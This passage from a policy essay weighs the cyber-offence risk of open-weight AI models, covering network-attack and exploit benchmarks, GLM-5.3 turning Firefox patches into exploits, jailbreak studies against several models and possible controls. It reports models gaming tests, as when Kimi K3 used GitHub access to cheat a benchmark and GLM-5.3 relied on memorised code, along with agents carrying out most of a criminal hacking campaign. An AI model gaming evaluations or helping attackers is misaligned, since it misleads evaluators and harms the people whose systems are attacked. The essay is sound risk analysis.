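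The open-weight models did worse on long attacks. AISI built a simulated company network of about 20 machines, called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps in order. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 stalled at around step 11, matching Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was never among the leading models at hacking.

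AISI could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or because they couldn't keep a long plan going. A better harness might fix the planning problem but probably not the lack of skill. AISI didn't tune its set-up to the open models and thinks its results slightly underestimate them. The underestimate may be larger for models that depend on their harness as heavily as Kimi K3 does.

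Kimi K3 later got further, reaching step 17 on average in joint tests by AISI and CAISI, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the best closed models did so in six or seven out of ten. AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once somebody has given it a way in.

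If an attacker can keep trying, a success rate of one in ten gives a better than even chance of at least one success in seven attempts, and about a 90% chance in 22. That rate is a very rough estimate, though, because it comes from one success in ten runs, and the simulation makes retries unusually easy. Nobody defends the network, no alarm goes off when the agent makes a mistake, and the designers made sure that a route to the target exists. In a real company, the first failed attempt might get the attacker noticed.

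Writing exploits is a separate skill. An exploit is a program or web page that uses a software flaw to do something the computer's owner hasn't allowed. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and awards credit for each stage of an exploit the model completes. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own scores for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

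| Model | Weights | ExploitBench | Who reported the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% | UK AISI / CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 41% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54% | Z.ai |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57% | CAISI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | 78% | Z.ai |

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders. It was one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. In July, AISI warned that its results couldn't be used to predict whether open models would make the same jump. GLM-5.3 nearly did so in August, according to its developer, Z.ai. Z.ai's own score isn't strictly comparable with CAISI's, though, and other evidence suggests a longer lag. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October by Jaeho Lee and Alexander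 Barry of Epoch AI, combines results from several tests and places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

The scores in the table include partial credit, so a score of 32% can mean many unfinished exploits and no finished one. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target, while the most capable models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

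Bug-finding scores need more caution than exploit scores. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scores 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. In a similar test, the security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code for GLM-5.3 to find. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can find a planted flaw by noticing what has changed, but this doesn't help it find flaws nobody has discovered yet. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so the finding doesn't show that GLM-5.3 is worse than its rivals, and these tests may overstate the ability of all of them.

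Irregular also ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks with many dependent stages. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, which is about eight months older.

### Six versions of Firefox

The most worrying result comes from tests on Firefox. When Mozilla repairs a security flaw in the browser, the repair appears in the public source code before users receive the update, so an attacker who reads it can work out the flaw and use it in the meantime. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 each of the six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026, along with what was public on that version's release day. For all six, the model built a web page that could read a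 file from a visitor's computer, such as one containing saved passwords, and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything.

Anthropic had reported a similar result with a closed model, Mythos Preview, which built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox repairs. That rate can't be compared directly with GLM-5.3's six out of six, because Anthropic counted repairs, while Epoch AI's researchers counted browser versions and let the model choose whichever flaws looked most useful.

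The same approach failed against Chrome, although the researchers spent about as much money on it. Ament and colleagues don't think this shows that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. Their attacks on the latest Firefox versions also relied on a flaw that nobody had published. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder.

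The first premise is therefore true for some targets. An open-weight agent can compromise a browser with 200 million users for a few days at a time and occasionally take over a small, badly defended network. There is no comparable evidence that it could get through the defences of a bank or a power company on its own.

### How much of this comes from the harness

In 2025, a suitable harness looked like the main thing that models lacked. Anthropic's *LLMs with cyber toolkits can conduct multistage cyber operations* (2025) describes work with Carnegie Mellon University in which general-purpose models with no special security training successfully attacked simulated networks with dozens of machines. The researchers had given the models a toolkit that turned their plans into working actions.

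Security engineer Niels Provos argues that the harness still matters most. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), he reports using a free harness, IronCurtain, to reproduce some of the discoveries that made Mythos famous and to find new flaws in widely used software. The models he used included Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM-5.1, all weaker than Mythos. The new flaws are better evidence than the reproduced ones, because someone who reproduces a published discovery already knows where to look.

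Two security companies tried to reproduce the Mythos discoveries with nearly the same models and got different results. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a test in which Semgrep ran Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and other models in Claude Code. Semgrep pointed the models at the files containing two of the flaws Mythos had found and asked them to find vulnerabilities. No model found either flaw, and most still failed when Semgrep named the exact function. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports success with some of the flaws using the closed models Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in OpenCode.

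The difference probably comes from how the two companies organised the work. Vidoc ran many attempts in parallel and used a second pass to filter out poor findings, while Semgrep seems to have relied on Claude Code's ordinary loop. This supports Provos's argument, though it isn't a controlled comparison. Both companies also sell security products, and Vidoc benefits if customers believe they need a good process more than they need Mythos.

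A third company, AISLE, went further and claimed that small open models could do part of the job. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, AISLE's founder gave the models the relevant pieces of code, and some recognised one of the flaws. This is much easier than a real search, which has to find that code among millions of lines without raising thousands of false alarms.

The Firefox result suggests the opposite, because GLM-5.3 needed very little help. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) describes a set-up with a few simple tools and one opening instruction, after which the model worked alone for up to 48 hours. A clever harness may be important when a model is nearly good enough for a task, but a more capable model can manage with a simple harness, as is also true of ordinary bug repair.

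Keeping one harness private would do little to prevent misuse, because free harnesses for security work already exist. Companies publish them for good reasons. Techzine's *No Mythos, no problem* describes OpenHack, a set of bug-finding agents that the Dutch company Hadrian released under the MIT licence after it had found hundreds of issues in open-source applications, including a dozen that the Dutch government uses. ndurner, a blogger who follows these tools, lists another from Visa that finds and repairs flaws. A criminal could also start from a general coding harness or have a model write one in an afternoon. The third premise is therefore false for harnesses, so the argument has to rest on the weights.

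### What an attack costs

A full 100-million-token run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. These are prices per attempt, and the cheapest attempts made the least progress. GLM-5.2 typically stalled about a third of the way through, so the cost of a completed attack with it is unknown and could be very high.

AISI also compared costs on short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, which removes this problem. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. For work that an open model can already do reliably, an attacker saves roughly 60% to 98%. This matters most for crimes that repeat the same attempt on thousands of targets, where a few dollars per attempt might otherwise wipe out the profit.

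The six successful Firefox attacks cost about $1,000 each, which almost any criminal could afford, but the researchers spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total. The rest paid for preliminary tests and an offline copy of the environment to keep the work away from real users. A criminal wouldn't need all of this, but one starting from nothing would surely waste some money before the first success. A first attack probably costs well over $1,000 and well under $100,000, and later ones cost less.

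Besides money, hosting companies are another potential barrier. A small group would normally rent a model as large as GLM-5.2 from one of them, and the company could in principle notice misuse and refuse the requests. No provider did so in the Firefox experiment, including Z.ai, the model's developer. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise but otherwise behaved as a real attacker would.

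It is less clear that a beginner could do the same. Ament and colleagues designed their experiment to imitate an unsophisticated hacker, but they are professional researchers. None of these tests measured how far a novice could get. An attacker also has to lure people to the web page, use what the page steals and avoid arrest, and the exploit doesn't help with any of these. The second premise seems right for someone with moderate skill and a few thousand dollars, but unproven for a complete beginner.

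### Recorded misuse

The best-documented crimes with AI agents involve closed models. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand payment for keeping it private. In November 2025, it reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work in that campaign. Its output also included useless or invented findings, which slowed the attackers down. Anthropic closed the accounts in both cases.

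Public cases of misuse involving open-weight models are fewer and less impressive. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that used an open-weight Qwen model, through Hugging Face's service, to write some of its commands. The team tentatively linked the malware to a Russian military hacking group. The model wrote text on request and did not work as an agent. A month later, the security company ESET reported finding ransomware that used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, but it turned out to be a prototype from researchers at New York University.

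By mid-2026, criminals were at least interested in better models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes Jason Baker, a security consultant who had seen people in Russian-language forums discuss how easily GLM-5.2 could be made to help with hacking. Some of those people may never carry out an attack.

The shortage of reported open-weight cases is weak evidence that such attacks are rare. Anthropic detected its two cases because the attackers' requests went through its own servers. When someone runs GLM-5.2 on a rented machine, no developer sees the requests, and the victim usually can't tell whether a model wrote the attack, or which one. Reports of misuse will therefore overstate the share of cases that involve closed models.

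### Refusals, monitoring and other sources of help

The 2025 cases count against the third premise, because the criminals got a leading company's agent to help them and didn't need open weights. But both attackers lost their accounts, and the company learned how they had worked. Someone who uses an open model avoids both risks.

Closed models have also become harder to misuse, at least the ones with the best safeguards. When the nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 offensive hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 refused none of them, while Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time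 but never worked against protected Claude models. They chose the techniques and work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, so the Claude result deserves some scepticism.

CAISI's results are more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a criminal purpose, and well-known tricks for getting around refusals didn't help much. But it never refused on ten exploit-writing tasks that stated no criminal purpose, so an attacker who left out the purpose would face few refusals. CAISI and AISI both point out that people who have a model's weights can also remove its refusals.

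Some closed models are less strict than Claude. The Next Web also reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of ways to get past the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that each method worked for almost any request. The developers can block these methods once they know about them, but nobody can do that for copies of GLM-5.2. Until the developers block them, criminals can use these strong closed models too.

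CAISI and AISI tested versions of the leading US models that lacked the companies' system-level safeguards, and ordinary customers can't get those versions. Mythos Preview was not on general sale. GLM-5.3's lag of six or seven months behind the closed frontier is therefore a lag behind models that most criminals can't use freely. For someone whose requests a good closed service would refuse, GLM-5.3 may have been the best hacking model available in September 2026, and it was probably a large improvement on the next best.

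Some attackers never needed a model. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without advanced AI, and an intelligence agency can hire people who do this for a living. Attackers have also long turned published patches into exploits before users update, though Ament and colleagues write that this used to take a great deal of time and expertise, or special access to a frontier model, so few bothered. The third premise is mostly false for states and expert criminals, who gain speed and lower costs. It is most convincing for people with some skill but no team, who would otherwise have to hire an expert or give up.

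### What defenders gain

Defenders have had better models for longer, and some have used them to find and fix security flaws. In a two-week project with Mozilla, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 in Firefox. Anthropic reports that Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to nearly a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025. After Mozilla got access to Mythos Preview, it fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026. It had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

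Those were closed models, so they are better evidence for giving defenders early access than for releasing open weights. The case for open weights is that most defenders weren't on Anthropic's list. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach involving OpenAI, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that has stopped one attack can stop millions more. Open models have a practical advantage here, because a closed model may refuse to analyse an attack for the victim. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, 1,097 of medium or high severity (SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026)). Those figures don't show how many flaws the projects have confirmed and repaired. Open-weight agents can also repair flaws, as they did in the NIST group's adapted harnesses.

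Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says Delangue's claim is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital can't change its methods within a week the way a ransomware gang can. The blogger jyn makes a related but more hopeful argument in *A year to fix security*, saying that frontier models can find and repair flaws fast enough to get ahead of attackers, but that the hard part is getting the repairs onto people's machines.

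The Firefox experiment shows how costly that delay can be. Every repair that Mozilla publishes protects users who have the update and informs attackers about those who don't. Firefox now ships updates weekly, and GLM-5.3 built its exploits in under two days. If a repair becomes public just after one release and goes out with the next, an attacker could have about five days to use it, plus however long people take to install the update. The more flaws defenders find and repair, the more of these openings they create. They still come out ahead if updates reach people quickly, because each repair closes a flaw for good. (Ament and colleagues make no claim about the overall balance between attackers and defenders.)

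So whether the fourth premise holds depends on who is defending. A browser maker with its own security team and automatic updates may gain more from these models than its attackers do, and Chrome withstood about $100,000 worth of attempts. A hospital with old equipment gains much less. It can't read or repair the software it runs, it may have to wait months for a supplier's update, and installing one could mean taking a scanner out of service. Small organisations like this are also the closest real-world match for the weakly defended network that Kimi K3 took over in one run out of ten.

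## What can still be controlled once harnesses and weights are public

Nobody can recall a harness or a set of weights once strangers have copied it. Anthropic's takedown notices did not even remove every copy of Claude Code's leaked source. But other decisions still affect what people can do with the copies:

| Point of control | Who holds it | Whom it can stop | Main cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
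| Harness defaults | Harness maintainers | Careless users and agents that go wrong | Extra prompts, blocked connections |
| Skills of a new open model | Its developer | People who can't retrain it | Less help with security work |
| Release date of the weights | Its developer | Anyone who needs a private copy, for a while | A wait |
| Hosting | Companies that rent out models | Customers they catch | Less privacy, wrongful refusals |
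| Advanced chips | Governments, mainly the US | Large laboratories in restricted countries | Licences and delays |
| Repairs | Software makers and their customers | Attackers who rely on the repaired flaw | Staff time, downtime |

Testing stops nobody by itself, but developers and governments use the results when they decide about a release.

### Harness code

A ban on attack harnesses would cover nearly every coding agent, because the same loop, shell tool and file editor can help someone repair a payments program or break into it. The ban would also be easy to evade, because a programmer can write the basic loop in about thirty lines and a model can write a fuller harness in two hours.

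A narrower rule could cover software made for attacks. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that China proposed such a rule in October. It would ban the export of technology that generates or mutates malware with AI and restrict the export of tools that find vulnerabilities automatically. The ban would do little harm to legitimate users. The restriction is harder to justify because defenders need to find flaws before they can repair them.

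Harness maintainers can do more about accidents, since many people never change the default settings. Blocking network access would be a sensible default. Paganini's *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* describes a test in which Kimi K3 could reach GitHub and used it to cheat. The recommended fix was to deny all connections by default instead of listing forbidden sites. That advice was for evaluators, but it would also help someone running an agent at home, because an agent that misread its task or followed instructions hidden in a web page couldn't send private files to a site the user never approved.

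The drawback is that the agent can't download a library or read documentation until the user allows it, and people who see too many requests may start approving them all. Allowing a preset list of common sites would reduce the requests, but most such lists would include GitHub, where anyone can upload files. Criminals can change the setting, so none of this hinders them.

### Removing attack skills before release

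Moonshot AI tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less useful to attackers before publishing its weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model had grown steadily better at exploiting flaws during training, although nobody had tried to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

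Moonshot measured the effect on its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the target run code the agent chooses, with the usual protections switched on. A version trained with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81.0%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

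The removal therefore undid only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Allowing three attempts hides some of the loss, though. If every attempt had the same chance of success *p*, the chance of at least one success in three would be 1 − (1 − *p*)³. On that assumption, *p* is about 54% with the security data and 43% without it, so an attacker would need an average of 2.4 attempts per success instead of 1.8. These figures are rough because real tasks vary in difficulty, but most attackers could make the extra attempts.

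Removing a skill from a model probably lasts longer than training it to refuse, which AISI says is often easy to reverse. Restoring the skill would require training, and few small groups can train a model with nearly three trillion parameters. But they might be able to make up for the missing skill with a better harness. The NIST group raised gpt-oss-120b's success at repairing flaws by 32 points without changing its weights, and a similar effort on exploits might recover much of the 9.5 points.

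Attackers can also choose another model. Moonshot itself reports that DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so no single developer can make the skill unavailable.

Ordinary programmers seem to have lost little. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scores 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. People who audit code for flaws presumably lost some of the same help that attackers did.

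Moonshot says it doesn't want to publish weights that extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been publicly available for at least three months. Maier points out that outsiders can't check this comparison because Moonshot used an internal test. The standard also loosens over time, since every advance in closed models permits a more dangerous open one, and it protects people only if defenders use the time between the two releases to prepare.

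### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because the model had become better at hacking than the company expected. 杨 (2026), in *智谱发布 GLM-5.3*, reports that Z.ai wanted to limit the model's potential for attack while keeping it useful for defence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, adds that Z.ai's plan included two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. The weights appeared on 28 August.

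Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, concludes that outsiders can't judge what the delay achieved. The delay didn't make the model safe, since Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to build their Firefox exploits in the following two months. It applied only to the weights, so subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could use the model from launch day, though Z.ai could see their requests and close their accounts.

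The licence also requires any company with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a security review before renting the model to others. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The requirement applies only to the largest cloud companies, so a criminal could rent the model from a smaller one.

### The dispute over open weights

US policy has concentrated on closed models. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes a January 2025 export rule that covered closed weights. The government announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and withdrew most of it in November 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that the government also put temporary export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable after Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards. The White House now has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models' hacking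 ability, but The Next Web says it reportedly doesn't cover open models, which, unlike closed ones, can't be withdrawn after release.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning that open models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Anthropic now names safety as its main worry about open weights, after previously emphasising the theft of intellectual property. OpenAI and Anthropic sell closed models and would gain from limits on open ones. AISI, which has no such interest, also warns about releasing highly capable hacking models, describing the risk as "persistent and irreversible".

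AISI also sets out much of the case for openness. People can run an open model without sending data to its developer. Researchers can study its weights, as AISI's own Model Transparency team does. An organisation that builds on the model doesn't have to worry that the developer will change or withdraw it. The export controls on Fable show why this independence matters outside the United States, where a customer could lose access to a closed model because of a dispute it had no part in.

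The DeepLearning.AI article argues that all users benefit when laboratories compete. It reports that GLM-5.3 cost $0.68 per task on one set of tests, compared with $2.34 for Claude Opus 5, which scored three points higher. Moonshot and Clem Delangue of Hugging Face emphasise defence. Moonshot gives the example of a team checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

Most of these benefits come from open models in general, not from the few that are best at hacking, which pose most of the danger. Limiting only those few would preserve much of what defenders of openness value, though it would deny the best tools to people who repair software. A model that is worse at hacking than those already public adds little risk, so this danger is not a good reason to restrict it.

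Enforcement is the harder problem. The US could stop Amazon or OpenAI from publishing weights, but it can't stop Moonshot or Z.ai, which make some of the strongest open models, so a US-only ban would leave attackers with nearly everything they have now. An effective limit would need China's cooperation. The Next Web reports that Xi Jinping has backed open weights while stressing "human control" over AI. It also cites Graham Webster of Stanford, who says China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse. The October proposal on malware suggests China's priorities may be widening.

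### Hosting companies

Most small groups rent the largest open models, so hosting companies can screen customers and close accounts. Cornelißen lists GLM-5.3 file sizes from 217 GB at the highest compression to 1,508 GB uncompressed. A Mac with 512 GB of memory, which costs about €10,000, can barely load a 467 GB version.

Screening works only if hosts do it, and it works best against careless criminals. No host stopped the Firefox experiment. Monitoring also takes away some of the privacy that attracts people to open models, and filters can block defenders. Cornelißen mentions an open-source maintainer whose commercial model refused to analyse a flaw in the maintainer's own software.

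### The US chip rule

On 19 November 2026, the US began to require licences for advanced chips in data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around limits on buying the chips by using data centres in third countries. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) says BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called remote access a "path of least resistance" for companies that couldn't buy chips.

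The rule applies above 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. Compute Law Blog gives 21,000 as the upper limit for the class of chips that includes Nvidia's H200. At that limit, the threshold is

12,000,000 / 21,000 ≈ 570 chips,

or about 70 servers with eight chips each. Newer chips have higher ratings, so fewer of them would reach it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that linked data centres count together, so a company can't avoid the rule by spreading its work across them.

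**Laboratories that train models.** Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips, so the rule could slow Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek and lengthen the lag. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. How much the rule slows training depends on what other chips the laboratories can get. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had made it easier to get permission to sell H200s directly to China. The Decoder also reports that the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that Moonshot had access to restricted Nvidia chips.

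The rule barely affects people who run downloaded models. One server with eight H200s has enough memory for the 8-bit version of GLM-5.3 and uses at most 1.4% of the threshold. A criminal group in Europe could rent one without coming under the rule, and even a small firm in China would be far below the limit. If the rule leaves Chinese developers with too little computing power to serve their customers, those customers can use the same open-weight models through a company elsewhere.

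The rule also burdens people who have nothing to do with Chinese laboratories, because it also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the US. A Malaysian university that wants to run its own open model may therefore have to wait for its supplier to get a licence.

### Testing with the harnesses people will use

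A developer can't withdraw published weights after learning that a safety test underestimated the model's capabilities, and testing with a plain harness makes an underestimate more likely. For example, an evaluator who ran Kimi K3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 only in OpenHands would have missed more than half of what it could do in openJiuwen.

Developers choose the harness carefully when they want a high score. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports results from the company's own harness on some coding tests, and on one of those tests it uses rival models' best scores across harnesses. Moonshot ran most of its K3.1 Pro tests in Claude Code. KrASIA reports that FrontierSWE, an independent test of difficult software projects, also used Claude Code for GLM-5.3, which ranked second. AISI, by contrast, did no special tuning for open models in its July hacking tests.

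Users also keep improving harnesses after a release. In the NIST group's nine before-and-after comparisons, an adapted harness removed between 10% and 80% of a model's failures. If it removes a share *r*, a score *s* becomes

1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*).

A model that scores 40% in a plain harness could then reach anywhere from 46% to 88%. Those tests measured repairs, and results for attacks may differ, but the range is too wide for any fixed safety margin to work.

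Evaluators could measure much of the effect themselves. They could try the model in several public harnesses on a small set of tasks and read the logs for hung commands, cut-off replies and malformed tool calls. A strong model could then adapt the best harness to fix these problems. The final score should come from fresh tasks, because the best of several noisy results is partly luck. A government institute can easily afford a full build using the NIST group's method.

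The margin then has to cover only later improvements, including those from retraining the model. If each of the last rounds of adaptation still adds five points when time runs out, the evaluator should assume that users will get well beyond the measured score. Evaluators should also remove the model's refusals first where they can, since attackers will.

All this requires access before the weights are public. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 after it launched as a hosted service on 16 July 2026, with the weights due by 27 July. Eleven days is enough time to adapt a harness, and users have only a short wait for the weights.

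### Using the lag to repair systems

AISI describes the lag as "preparation time", in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to strengthen their basic security and use AI to defend themselves.

Whether the lag is long enough depends on the slowest step. Suppose, using invented times, that the lag is six months. A browser maker that needs a month to find a flaw, two weeks to repair it and two weeks to get the update to users finishes four months early. A medical supplier that needs four months to find and repair a flaw, and whose hospitals take another five months to install the update, finishes three months late. A two-week delay like Z.ai's would shorten the hospitals' exposure from about 13 weeks to 11.

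Preparation also depends on who gets the closed models. The DeepLearning.AI article says both Anthropic and OpenAI require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models. Registration keeps out some criminals, but it may also keep out a volunteer who maintains a widely used library. Governments could arrange access for such people and pay for the repairs.

Unlike the other measures, a patch works whatever model or harness the attacker has, and it doesn't require anyone to distinguish honest users from criminals. But suppliers no longer issue updates for some equipment, and its owners can use the lag only to replace it or take it off the network.
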